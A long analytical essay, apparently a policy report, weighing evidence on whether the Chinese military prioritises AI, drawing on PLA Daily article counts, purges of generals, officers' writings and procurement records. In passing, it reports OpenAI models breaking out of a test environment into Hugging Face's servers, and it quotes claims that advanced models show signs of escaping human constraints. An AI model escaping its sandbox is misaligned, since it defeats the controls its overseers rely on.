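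Even this may overstate the change. Lim adds that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. If they exactly tripled, the share of them that affirm the commander's authority grew by only about 13%, and because the tripling is approximate, the share may not have grown at all. So the newspaper's position on who decides has been stable, which fits what Lim says about its message since 2018.

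PLA writers' interest in data quality has grown much faster than their interest in AI generally. By the same calculation, articles on AI and data rose from about 0.9% of all AI articles to about 3.1%, and Lim counted another 71 in the first half of 2026.

The first row of the table is the most useful for the priority statement. If PLA Daily printed about the same number of articles each year, around 17,000 by Lim's totals, the share mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from around 6% to around 15%. This is a big change in what the Central Military Commission lets its newspaper print. But the measure is very generous, because it would count a story about something else that mentions a drone once. Lim counted about 209 articles a month in 2025, while Wang and colleagues found only one or two a month on AI in kill chains, so most of the 209 can't be about using AI to find and hit targets.

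A keyword search could also count an article about how the Pentagon keeps a human in the loop as an affirmation of Chinese commanders' authority. Nor does it distinguish a front-page commentary from a short item on an inside page, although the ranking of sources depends on that difference. Lim acknowledges the general problem and says his numbers show how often the newspaper frames an issue in a certain way but don't replace a close reading of each article.

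### Does Xi want AI because he distrusts his officers?

Lim uses the counts to support a larger thesis. Xi has removed most of the commanders he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, and the PLA is buying AI to help commanders make decisions. Lim thinks both are happening because Xi doesn't trust his officers' competence and hopes that machines can make up for their shortcomings. Part of this idea comes from Probasco and her CSET colleagues, who had already made the point about decision-support systems.

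PLA Daily barely mentions this reason for wanting AI. Its writers treat AI as an assistant that processes information and proposes options, and they say that only a person can bear responsibility for war. They make the case in terms of battlefields and command more than 20 times as often as in terms of party control. Lim concludes that the leadership is imposing substitution on a military whose stated position opposes it, and he doubts that the effort will succeed.

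The second part of his argument is about data. A decision-support tool that uses readiness reports is only as reliable as those reports, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report good news. Tools that learn from sonar or satellite images are much less exposed to this problem. Mentions of data fabrication in PLA Daily rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026, and well over a hundred articles discuss AI and data integrity together. Lim tried several combinations of search terms but found no article that connects fear of the purges with bad data for military AI, only articles on civilian fraud, enemy deception and technical flaws.

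The argument is clever, and the part about data seems right, since a model trained on false reports will reproduce them. The counts are much weaker evidence for the claim about Xi's motives.

PLA Daily belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, and Lim says that nothing appears in it without institutional authorization. If so, Xi's own commission has approved the insistence on human commanders for eight years, and it's hard to see how that insistence can show a military institution resisting him. Xi may agree with it. A leader who wants obedience has good reason to keep a named officer responsible for each decision, because he can punish an officer but not software.

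The timing doesn't settle much either. Xi called for intelligentization in 2017, and Lim's counts were already rising long before the two most senior remaining operational commanders were purged in January 2026. Lim could answer that the distrust is older than the recent purges. In *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?* (2024), Lim argued that Xi's earlier military reforms responded to party leaders having delegated too much to the PLA and overseen it too little. That is plausible, but a long-standing motive can't explain why AI coverage grew when it did, whereas the war in Ukraine and the arrival of much better AI models can.

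The American comparison also weakens the inference. The Pentagon buys decision-support software too, and its policy requires human judgement over the use of force. Its interest in the Maven Smart System can be explained without a president's distrust of generals. To support Lim's thesis, analysts would want evidence they would expect from distrust but not from ordinary military ambition, such as orders that let software overrule a commander, or systems that report commanders' decisions to Beijing.

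Lim offers two readings of the missing articles. Either PLA writers don't see the connection between purges and bad data, or they see it and can't print it. He says open sources can't settle which is true, and he rests his case on the second, weaker reading. He then goes too far when he suggests that an army can't address a problem it can't discuss in its newspaper. Armies have internal reports and closed meetings, and Lim himself cites disciplinary rules from the end of 2025 in which the Central Military Commission warned against fabricated training results.

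### Enthusiasm and caution

Official writing about AI is full of warnings as well as ambition, so people can find quotations to show either that China is racing ahead or that it is holding back. On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily published an article arguing that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment". The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) attributed this view to the whole military. That would normally be a mistake under the ranking above, but Lim's counts suggest that the headline was close to accurate, because PLA Daily has published the same view so many times.

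Another PLA Daily article warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. According to Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the article called for action to stop this from harming PLA operations. Someone with no intention of using language models in operations would have little reason to write that. Such warnings are about how to use military AI well, and if anything they slightly support the priority statement.

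Fear of other countries' AI can have the same effect. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in Qiushi, the party's main theory journal, about the use of AI for intelligence, target recognition and combat in the war with Iran. Trivium China (2026) quotes him on AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare. He was describing a danger, but a PLA reader could easily take the article as a reason to buy more AI.

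Other warnings concern losing control of AI altogether. On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should keep AI safe and controllable. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that worries about human extinction from AI, lists the speech as an encouraging sign. Thirteen days later Xi asked the Politburo for more military use of unmanned, intelligent technology. The two speeches are compatible, since Xi can want powerful military AI that obeys orders, but quoting only one of them is misleading.

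A week after the Shanghai speech, Qiushi's website carried a commentary on an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. In *Who Takes the Blame for AI Possibly Losing Control?* (2026), Zhong Yan blamed America's light regulation and concluded that the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop or use AI. The AI researcher Zeng Yi was more cautious in a dialogue printed in People's Daily (2026), saying that countries must keep AI from turning into an "arms race" and that it would be better to slow down a little than to rush. But he was talking about superintelligent AI, and speaking as an individual expert.

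The strongest warning came on 16 November, when Qiushi published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

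How much weight the essay deserves again depends on the ranking. Table.Media's *National security* (2026) notes that party members generally treat what appears in Qiushi as political guidance. But Xi didn't sign the essay, and Qing Yuan may be a person or a pen name for a group of editors. Qiushi's website republished the passage on 27 November in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so the editors didn't consider it a mistake. It still has much less authority than a Politburo decision, and jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view and that it doesn't call for slowing down.

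The essay also discusses military AI, without mentioning the PLA. Qing Yuan writes that armed forces are deploying autonomous platforms faster, that intelligent command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing blames "individual countries" for export controls and says the resulting distrust has made it hard to cooperate on controlling military AI. The essay proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and holding long-term talks on autonomous weapons. This would require nothing of the PLA in the meantime, though starting with subjects that are easier to agree on may just be realistic diplomacy.

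## Checking whether orders from the top are carried out

Xi can ask for an intelligent military system, but other people have to specify it, buy it, connect it and teach brigades to use it. Outsiders can't directly observe whether these people do so. They rely heavily on news of who has gained or lost a post, and on what officers and engineers write about the obstacles they face.

### From the commission to a brigade

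At least half a dozen bodies share responsibility for military AI. Suppose the Central Military Commission orders software that lets the navy and the rocket force share targets. The commission's Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, would have to specify what commanders need. The Central Military Commission also has a Science and Technology Commission, which promotes research. The Academy of Military Science works out how troops could fight with new technology, while laboratories such as those at the National University of Defense Technology write and test the algorithms.

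The navy and the rocket force could each buy a product that doesn't work with the other's, or with what the Equipment Development Department has bought. The Information Support Force has to carry the data. A brigade then has to install the software, keep its data in usable form, train its officers, and trust the software's output enough to fire a missile based on it. Outsiders don't know exactly how these bodies divide the work, and a real order may skip some steps. But an order could stall at any step it does go through without anyone refusing it.

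Xi has shortened one part of this path. According to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of essays by China specialists, the chain of command has run straight from the commission to the theatre commands since 2016. It used to pass through the services and four powerful general departments. The change should help with combat orders, but it helps much less with software that several services have to buy separately.

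In April 2024 the Information Support Force replaced part of the old Strategic Support Force. Xi called the new force a key pillar for planning, building and running the PLA's information network. Wang and colleagues report that in June 2025 the PLA gave it a university by taking over a college of the National University of Defense Technology and raising its rank. The university offers ten majors, including big data and data links. This is decent evidence that orders were carried out, because somebody had to move staff and students. But leaders dissolved the Strategic Support Force after only about eight years, which suggests that it was not doing what they wanted.

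### Who has gone

The current wave of purges started in the parts of the PLA that buy weapons and operate missiles:

- July 2023: Xi replaced the commander and the political commissar of the rocket force.
- October 2023: Li Shangfu lost his job as defence minister. He had run the Equipment Development Department until 2022, and Zhang Youxia had run it before him.
- October 2025: the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Miao Hua, who had headed its political department.
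- 24 January 2026: the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, by then the PLA's top general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department.
- 28 August 2026: both men lost their seats on the state Central Military Commission, the party commission's counterpart in the government, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).
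- 21 September 2026: the Politburo approved their expulsion from the party, and their cases went to military prosecutors.
- 29 October 2026: a meeting of the Central Committee confirmed the earlier purges. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counts 33 party expulsions that day.

Five of the six officers Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are now gone. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim notes that the post of joint staff chief fell vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution.

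The purges also go far below the commission. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of more than 100 senior officers purged or possibly purged since 2022. In an essay for CSIS, MIT political scientist Taylor Fravel uses these cases to calculate that the purges have affected about 52% of the PLA's roughly 176 most senior posts.

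This percentage includes many officers who had disappeared from public view. Of the 101 officers counted, China had officially expelled or dismissed only 36 by February 2026. Counting only those 36, the share would be at most about a fifth. The true figure is probably well above that, since Beijing often confirms a removal months after the officer vanishes. Phoebe Zhang (2026), for instance, reported in *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* that six more generals lost their seats in the legislature in June.

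Several of the vacant posts matter for AI. In early 2026 the director of the Equipment Development Department was missing, along with up to four deputy chiefs of the Joint Staff Department, and the army, navy, air force and rocket force all had acting commanders. By August newly promoted generals were running key commands, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026), though acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to hold many other senior jobs.

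### Disruption or a clear-out

What the purges mean for AI depends partly on why Xi carried them out. The official statement in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) accuses the two generals of forming cliques, being disloyal and taking bribes to arrange promotions. It doesn't mention AI or delayed weapons programmes.

Thomas Christensen of Columbia University calls the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia a red herring, because the whole PLA has long been corrupt. He thinks Xi either saw Zhang as a political threat or interpreted his slow progress on military goals as disloyalty. Fravel also suspects that poor performance was a major reason. A study of the officers' careers in the journal China Leadership Monitor found that most of the purges look like attempts to clean up corruption-prone parts of the PLA.

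Xi's purges of generals would support the statement that AI is a priority if he sacrificed them because they were modernizing too slowly, but would reveal very little about AI if he acted out of fear of a rival. The published charges don't show that he sacrificed anyone for the sake of AI, so the purges shouldn't count as evidence that he did.

There is fairly strong evidence that the purges have disrupted the PLA in the short term. Officers normally spend three to five years in a grade before promotion, and Fravel calculates that the purges have removed more than a third of the people eligible for the top operational jobs. Bonny Lin of CSIS found that the PLA took three or four days to respond to political events with large exercises around Taiwan in 2024, but 19 days in April 2025 and 12 days that December. The Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, had no commander from March to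 December.

These are only four exercises, and Lin accepts that politics could explain the delays. The December exercise also fits poorly with the disruption argument, because Lin describes it as well planned and it took place seven days after the new commander's appointment. The new commander had been the deputy, so he and his staff may well have prepared it while the top post was empty. On the border with India, the number of exercises stayed about the same despite the purges, though Suyash Desai, who counted them, warns that their quality may have fallen.

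The more favourable reading is that Xi is removing obstacles. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University accepts the disruption but expects it to pass. He thinks the replacements will be better educated and more technically literate, and that Xi will trust them more. Brian Hart of CSIS adds that Xi might favour younger officers with hands-on experience of AI systems. In a statement relayed by Xinhua, the party claims that the fight against corruption has already improved the PLA's combat effectiveness, though it would be unlikely to say otherwise.

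Wuthnow points out that the PLA emerged stronger from Xi's reforms of 2015 and 2016. John Culver of Brookings describes an earlier purge, between 1989 and 1992, after the Tiananmen crackdown. The party replaced six of the seven regional commanders and cut the Central Military Commission from ten members to four, and the officers who gained power went on to modernize the PLA. Culver says corruption deepened after 2002, though. So the purge did not prevent modernization, but it also did not make the army permanently clean or obedient.

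The two readings are compatible if the damage comes first and the benefit later. For AI, the damage probably depends on the kind of system. A brigade can buy translation software even if the post of joint staff chief in Beijing is vacant. But a network that shares targets between services, the kind of system Xi asked the Politburo for in July 2026, needs senior people to settle whose standards apply and who pays. Vacancies at the top are therefore likely to hurt his most ambitious AI project more than they hurt the small purchases that make up most of the procurement notices.

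Arms sales give a rough check on procurement. Sputnik's *中国八家公司进入2025年全球百强军工企业* (2026) reports that the eight Chinese companies among the world's 100 largest arms producers increased their combined arms revenue by 3.2% in 2025, to $98 billion. Revenue across all 100 companies rose by 7.7%, according to *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade. The Chinese companies' revenue had fallen by about 10% in 2024, which SIPRI linked to corruption cases that delayed or cancelled contracts. This looks like disruption followed by a partial recovery. But the totals cover ships, aircraft and ammunition, and AI is probably a small part of them.

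A better test would compare AI purchases by offices that lost their chiefs with purchases by offices that didn't, before and after each removal. A drop only in the first group would support the view that the removals disrupted purchasing. Support for the more favourable reading would come from signs that the new leaders are doing something their predecessors couldn't, such as making the services adopt one data standard or cancelling duplicate projects. The new leaders' backgrounds would also be evidence, since appointing a missile engineer to run the equipment department would suggest different priorities from appointing another discipline inspector.

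A prediction of later improvement also needs a date, because without one it can't be proven wrong. If officers promoted in 2026 need the usual three to five years in a grade, the new leadership should have settled in by about 2031. If the military is still making incompatible purchases then, that would be strong evidence against the idea that the purges removed the obstacle.

According to the China Leadership Monitor, the purges show that Xi can remove powerful subordinates, but also that the bureaucracy had ignored his earlier demands for professionalism. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) describes the shrunken commission as an extension of Xi's will. An obedient commission makes it easier to issue orders, but procurement officers may still lack the competence to carry them out. Christensen and Lim both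 think frightened officers have a reason to pass on only good news.

### What officers want from AI and what they lack

Officers' writing shows more about what happens to orders at lower levels. The RAND review by Wang and colleagues covers PLA news media and 16 academic journals from January 2024 to July 2025. Some of the journals belong to PLA institutions, and others are AI or defence journals in which PLA researchers often publish.

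The officers mostly hope AI will shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it, by combining information that separate systems now hold and by letting drones coordinate their own attacks. One group at the Air Force Engineering University is working on software that guesses an unmanned aircraft's purpose, so that defenders don't waste missiles on a decoy. Studies of weapons far outnumber studies of logistics.

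A shortage of real-world data is one of the main gaps the researchers admit. Underwater sensors are limited, and there are few recordings of complicated air combat. They suggest collecting more data, standardizing measurements across systems, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that can learn from small samples. All of these are sensible, but artificial data can't easily teach a model about enemy tactics its designers haven't thought of.

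Another gap is officers' limited understanding of AI. PLA Daily compared AI to a violin and wrote that "what really matters is the skill of the player." Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that officers must ask the right questions and know the software's limits. Other writers propose standard AI courses, a library of practice cases, and software that presents its options differently depending on the user.

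The articles also express concern that AI will create new ways to lose. An enemy could feed the software fake signals, maps and videos, plant backdoors, or attack the power plants that supply computing centres. Even without enemy interference, models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, and officers may stop looking for information that the software doesn't show them. Two PLA authors warned that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it.

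Wang and colleagues found little about other dangers that Western specialists often discuss, such as AI helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, AI systems acting outside human control, political instability, and escalation. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested in these risks, may write about them only in restricted journals, or may leave them to civilian experts. They can't tell which explanation is right. They also found no articles on making military AI politically reliable, perhaps because everyone assumes that it must be.

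Units report using AI in logistics, but the review found concepts and no concrete applications for speeding up combat decisions or for cooperation between several AI-controlled systems. This difference is the most telling result on whether orders are carried out. Censorship could explain it, but so could a tendency to carry out simple projects first.

### Which obstacles recur

A June 2024 CSET study by Sam Bresnick provides an earlier baseline. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Of these, 20 had authors from PLA institutions, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from other universities. The remaining 11 came from companies without clear PLA links, a ministry or authors with no stated affiliation. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead.

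| Obstacle | CSET: articles from 2020–2022 | Wang and colleagues: articles from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Little combat data, exercises unlike real war, some records only on paper | Still scarce and poorly integrated |
| Communications | Slow, fragile links, especially for drones | Bandwidth, delay and interference remain research problems |
| Cyber security | Enemies could tamper with data and algorithms | Backdoors, malicious code, attacks on computing centres |
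| Trust in AI | Hard to explain, predict or control | Hallucinations, deception, over-reliance on what the software shows |
| Sensors | Well below the best foreign products | Limits mentioned mainly under water |
| Common standards | Few for data or unmanned equipment | Proposals to standardize measurements |
| Testing | Costly, and unable to cover every situation | Not among the main gaps |
| Officers' AI skills | Workforce problems raised, but not analysed | A main gap |

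The first four obstacles in the table clearly recur, and the problem of common standards partly recurs. This is some evidence of slow execution, since the PLA had been promising better data and networks for years. The last rows are harder to interpret. Testing may be missing from the later review because the PLA improved it or because that review looked at different journals. Officers' skills may look like a new obstacle only because the CSET study deliberately excluded workforce issues.

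Findings about escalation depend heavily on which articles a study includes. Most of the scholars cited in Bresnick's CSET study thought that AI and other new technologies could make war between major powers more likely or harder to contain, whereas Wang and colleagues found little on the subject. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which were bound to find people who write about escalation, while many of the later articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed are engineering papers on subjects like tracking ships and planning drone routes. Tighter censorship could also explain some of the difference, so it doesn't establish that the PLA stopped worrying about escalation.

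### Does a published complaint show a real weakness?

Here too, a complaint can be a request for money, though people often quote these articles as admissions of weakness. The vice-chairman of a Chinese sensor industry association wrote that China's sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones and called for an industrial policy to fund the country's sensor makers. He may be right about the sensors, but he would have had a reason to write this even if the gap were small.

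Engineering papers have a milder version of the same problem. Engineers who present a new way to transmit data from drones have to explain why the existing ways aren't good enough. Hundreds of such papers show that the PLA hasn't fully solved drone data transmission, and neither has any other military. The CSET study also counts recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA could damage an author's career. That is reasonable, but it means nearly any proposal for improvement becomes evidence that something is wrong.

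Self-criticism is also a party habit. For years the PLA has used "five incapables" to describe officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops and handle surprises. The leadership also warns of "peace disease", the decline of an army that doesn't fight. A junior author who repeats these slogans risks nothing and adds almost no information. The slogans are more informative when leaders use them, though leaders also have a motive, since doubts about officers justify harder training and tighter control.

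Like the PLA, the US military seems to struggle to make AI trustworthy, use its data well and protect its networks, according to CSET. CSET thinks collecting military data, building good sensors, setting standards and testing may be particular problems for the PLA, though it didn't compare the two militaries systematically. Shared problems can still delay China's plans, but they don't show that China is behind.

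Specific and slightly embarrassing complaints deserve the most weight. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data existed only on paper and that staff seldom digitized it. It's hard to see why they would make this up. The problem matters because a model can't learn from records that haven't been digitized. Still, they were writing between 2020 and 2022, and the PLA could fix such a problem quickly if someone senior cared about it.

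The PLA has gone so long without a major war that the shortage of combat data described in the articles is believable, whatever their authors' motives. But the shortage can't be equally bad for every task. CSIS reports record Chinese air and naval activity around Taiwan in 2025, and those patrols probably collect plenty of real radar and sonar readings. The PLA may therefore have good data on how an American destroyer appears to its sensors but almost none on how the ship's captain would fight.

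The complaints make it quite likely that the PLA has trouble with combat data and with connecting its systems. They are weaker evidence that the PLA is worse than other militaries at AI, and they can't show how bad the problems are now. They could understate the problems, because censors may remove mention of the worst ones and most of the authors don't see secret projects.

The doubts about officers are the most serious for execution because AI may not resolve them. Software can help an officer judge a situation, but an officer with poor judgment will also struggle to notice when the software is wrong. A model trained on past data is least reliable when something unexpected happens. Lim argues that Xi hopes machines will make up for weak commanders, but Xi would still need capable people to use them. When he removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the commission lost its last members with battlefield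 experience.

Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether the PLA follows a proposal to train personnel by lending them temporarily to large civilian projects that use AI. Such loans would be better evidence than another article about AI literacy, because a unit that lends out a good officer has to work without that officer.

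## Using Chinese military procurement records

Procurement notices show what PLA units have tried to buy, whereas officers' articles describe what the PLA would like to have. Issuing a notice is a slightly more serious step than publishing an article, because companies will respond and someone has to fund the purchase. The records are therefore mainly evidence about resources and execution.

Although the PLA is secretive, it advertises for software, partly to curb corruption. In *PLA Procurement Website*, the arms control specialist Lewis (2005) described the launch of a PLA purchasing site that was supposed to promote "integrity, fairness and openness". The PLA also wants bids from companies it has never dealt with, which Probasco and colleagues think explains why some requests are so explicit.

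### How 66,207 records became 343 AI contracts

Analysts collect public notices, pick out the ones about AI, sort them by purpose and supplier, and check samples against the Chinese text. The choices they make at each step can change the result.

CSET has published three large studies of this kind. The oldest, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), started with 66,207 records that PLA units and state defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. About a quarter were confidential or secret, so outsiders could see little more than a title. This was true of about 12% of contract awards but about 52% of "requirements", in which a unit describes a technology it needs. The public record is therefore much less complete on what the PLA thinks it lacks than on what it has bought.

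The researchers searched the titles of the 18,354 public notices of contract awards for 14 words, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm" and "learning", and got 523 hits. Many were irrelevant, since the Chinese word for "learning" also appears in contracts for military education. They checked the hits by hand and removed 180, which left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the total.

They kept ordinary off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, but excluded drone wing parts and "intelligent welding systems". Another team could reasonably have excluded the drones, since a person may well fly them by remote control. A title search can also miss contracts for software that uses AI if none of the 14 words appear in the title. The table shows how much such choices affect the results.

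| What counts | AI contracts | All public awards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every keyword hit | 523 | 18,354 | 2.8% |
| Hits that survived the check by hand | 343 | 18,354 | 1.9% |
| The same, without intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 222 | 18,354 | 1.2% |
| Checked hits, service branches only | 188 | 3,726 | 5.0% |
| Checked hits, Ground Force only | 58 | 682 | 8.5% |

Someone could truthfully quote any of these numbers. The 1.9% is low partly because most of the 18,354 awards came from state defence companies, research institutes and other bodies outside the service branches, and because they included purchases such as toilet seats and ball bearings. The 5% is probably the better measure of the armed forces' own AI buying. The study also uses the share of contracts to estimate the PLA's total AI spending, so any error in the share also affects that estimate.

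The researchers sorted the 343 contracts by purpose. They put 121 under intelligent and autonomous vehicles, 63 under intelligence and surveillance, 38 under maintenance and logistics, 29 under information and electronic warfare, 22 under simulation and training, 15 under command and control, and 14 under target recognition. The other 41 fit none of these categories. Command and control's 4% share is surprisingly small given how much PLA writers discuss it. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most important projects of this kind are probably secret. Vague titles like "smart management systems" also make contracts hard to classify.

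To check their labels, they had an AI research assistant called Elicit label the same contracts. Elicit agreed with them in only 50% of cases. One of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels, which raised agreement to 62%. Even this is generous, because Elicit had learned from the researchers' labels. On the other hand, language models were much weaker in 2021 than they are now, so many of the mistakes may have been Elicit's. In any case, a few wrong labels could noticeably change a small category's share. If ten of the 41 leftover contracts really belonged under command and control, its share would rise from 4% to 7%.

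The contracts were modest. The 205 with a stated value averaged $240,000, and the largest was $3 million. The Ground Force paid about $900,000 for "drone swarm targets" and ordered software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions. The navy's aviation university hired Harbin Engineering University to work on automatic detection of targets at sea. Another contract, worth $275,000, was for an "intelligent packaging system" for bullets.

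### Contracts from 2023 and 2024

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The Foreign Policy Research Institute based its account of a "whole-of-nation" model on this study.

The researchers replaced the 14 words with a list of several hundred and then tested each candidate notice in two ways. They checked its title against another list of keywords, and they had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge the notice against a written definition. They accepted the result when both tests agreed and had a person decide when the tests disagreed.

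This is a sensible way to save labour, but it can't catch cases that both tests get wrong. The title list includes words as general as "data", "server" and "analysis", and the definition covers the collection and processing of data as well as anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems. So an ordinary database could probably pass both tests. The researchers checked a subset by hand but don't give an error rate.

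The difference between the 343 contracts from 2020 and the 2,857 in the newer study does not show that the PLA's purchases grew sharply, because the newer study covers two years instead of eight months and uses a much broader definition. A comparison within the newer dataset is safer. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, but from May to December the number rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. This is a 20% increase, though the study reports 16%, apparently because it divided by the 2024 figure instead of the 2023 one. The stated value of the contracts rose by 12.5%, to $183.2 million.

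The increase lends some support to the statement about resources. But the study does not give the total number of PLA contracts in those months, so the PLA may have published more notices of every kind while AI's share stayed flat.

The contracts were also still small. The 2,090 with a stated value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 on average, which is close to the average for 2020. 3,789 organisations bid for at least one contract, 1,560 won one and 338 won two or more. The top 25 organisations won 23% of the contracts.

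### Who supplies the PLA

The two studies' findings on military-civil fusion seem to conflict. In 2021 Fedasiuk and colleagues reported that private companies were the PLA's main suppliers of AI equipment, making up 166 of 273 suppliers (61%). In 2025 McFaul and colleagues reported that eleven of the fifteen top contract winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. Most of the difference probably comes from how each team counted, rather than from state firms regaining business.

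The 61% is private companies' share of suppliers, with each supplier counted once however much it sold. (At one point the study describes it as their share of contracts, but the figure matches their share of suppliers.) In 2020 most suppliers won a single contract, and none won more than four. The 2025 ranking lists the fifteen suppliers with the most contracts, which favours big organisations and would leave out small firms with one contract each, however many there were.

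The researchers in 2025 also credited each subsidiary's contracts to its parent. This cut the number of repeat winners from 439 to 338 and moved the conglomerates up the ranking. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, has 90 contracts by this count. It has only four in the 2021 list of suppliers, apparently because that study counted subsidiaries separately.

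The buyers were different too. The biggest buyer in the 2020 data was a state company rather than a branch of the PLA. This was the missile and satellite maker China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, with 82 of the 343 contracts. A private firm that sold it a sensor was in effect a subcontractor. State companies placed a smaller share of the orders in the newer data, so they appear there mostly as sellers.

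The 2025 study has enough detail to compare three measures of the same 338 repeat winners. The number of contracts won by state-owned companies is an estimate based on their average contract value.

| Repeat winners, 2023–24 | Organisations | Contracts | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 (72%) | 764 (about 48%) | $100.8 million (26%) |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 (16%) | 423 (about 26%) | $43.4 million (11%) |
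| State-owned companies | 40 (12%) | about 410 (26%) | $242.9 million (63%) |

Private companies make up almost three-quarters of the repeat winners but received only about a quarter of the money. Military-civil fusion therefore looks very successful by number of winners, but the old conglomerates still dominate by contract value. Money is probably the best guide to whom the PLA relies on, though a cheap algorithm can matter more than an expensive rack of servers. The table leaves out the 1,222 organisations that won only once, which took roughly 43% of all the contracts. If most of them are small private firms, as seems likely, the table understates the private share.

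"Private" is a loose label here too. McFaul and colleagues count a company as a nontraditional vendor if it doesn't report state ownership or an affiliation with a research institution. Sichuan Tengden qualifies, but its founder used to be deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments have invested heavily in it. Its sale of the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA's Rocket Force is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. The sale was a success for military-civil fusion, but the company already had ties to the defence industry.

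East China Normal University is a better example of the PLA reaching beyond its usual partners. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates the university's military ties as low risk, yet the university won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned platforms interpret their surroundings.

It is not clear that Beijing's policy caused any of this. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, when China's technology sector was growing so quickly that many of them might have existed anyway. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the CSET researchers have since argued in Foreign Affairs that subsidies and tax breaks encourage civilian firms to adapt their products for the PLA. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing firms that got the subsidies with similar firms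 that didn't.

Private firms won 61% of the contracts on which they appear as bidders, almost the same as the 63% for state companies. However, each notice names at most the three most competitive bidders, so a private firm that regularly finished fifth would not lower the 61%.

### What PLA units ask for

Requests for proposals describe the product in more detail than award notices do, so they are better for finding out what the PLA wants. Probasco and colleagues gathered more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024 using the same mix of keywords and a language model, then read a large subset themselves.

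Many of the requests concern ships and submarines. Units asked for software that tracks ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, and for models of normal shipping traffic that make unusual movements easier to spot. Others wanted to predict tides and fog, map the ocean's background noise, build 3D images of small underwater objects or help torpedoes find their targets. Finding American submarines is a plausible reason for much of this, though the same ocean data would also be useful for fishing.

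Requests for decision support range from tactical to very ambitious. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest and political tension, at home or abroad, from news, social media and business data.

The deepfake requests are unusually explicit. One unit wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would let operators search a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and replace faces in videos. Another asked for four models to detect deepfakes and three datasets to test them on. A third wanted portable deepfake equipment for Tibet, which suggests that the targets include people inside China.

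Many of the other requests are less dramatic. One, for a security system, listed over 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another was for equipment to inspect phones, partly to check whether their owners had been gambling. Some units asked for American chips, the subject of CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026).

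Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. Most budgets were small, and many deadlines were only three to six months away. They conclude that the PLA is running many quick trials and doesn't expect every one to succeed.

The small budgets are weak evidence that the PLA is experimenting with AI. The PLA presumably buys its most expensive and sensitive systems through secret contracts or directly from a chosen supplier, so a collection of public requests would contain mostly small purchases even if its AI programme were enormous. The short deadlines are better evidence, since secrecy doesn't explain them. But a unit can also set a short deadline because it is buying something ordinary, such as cameras, that a supplier already has in stock. Many requests also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which is a strange rule for an army that wants to experiment,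 because it shuts out new companies.

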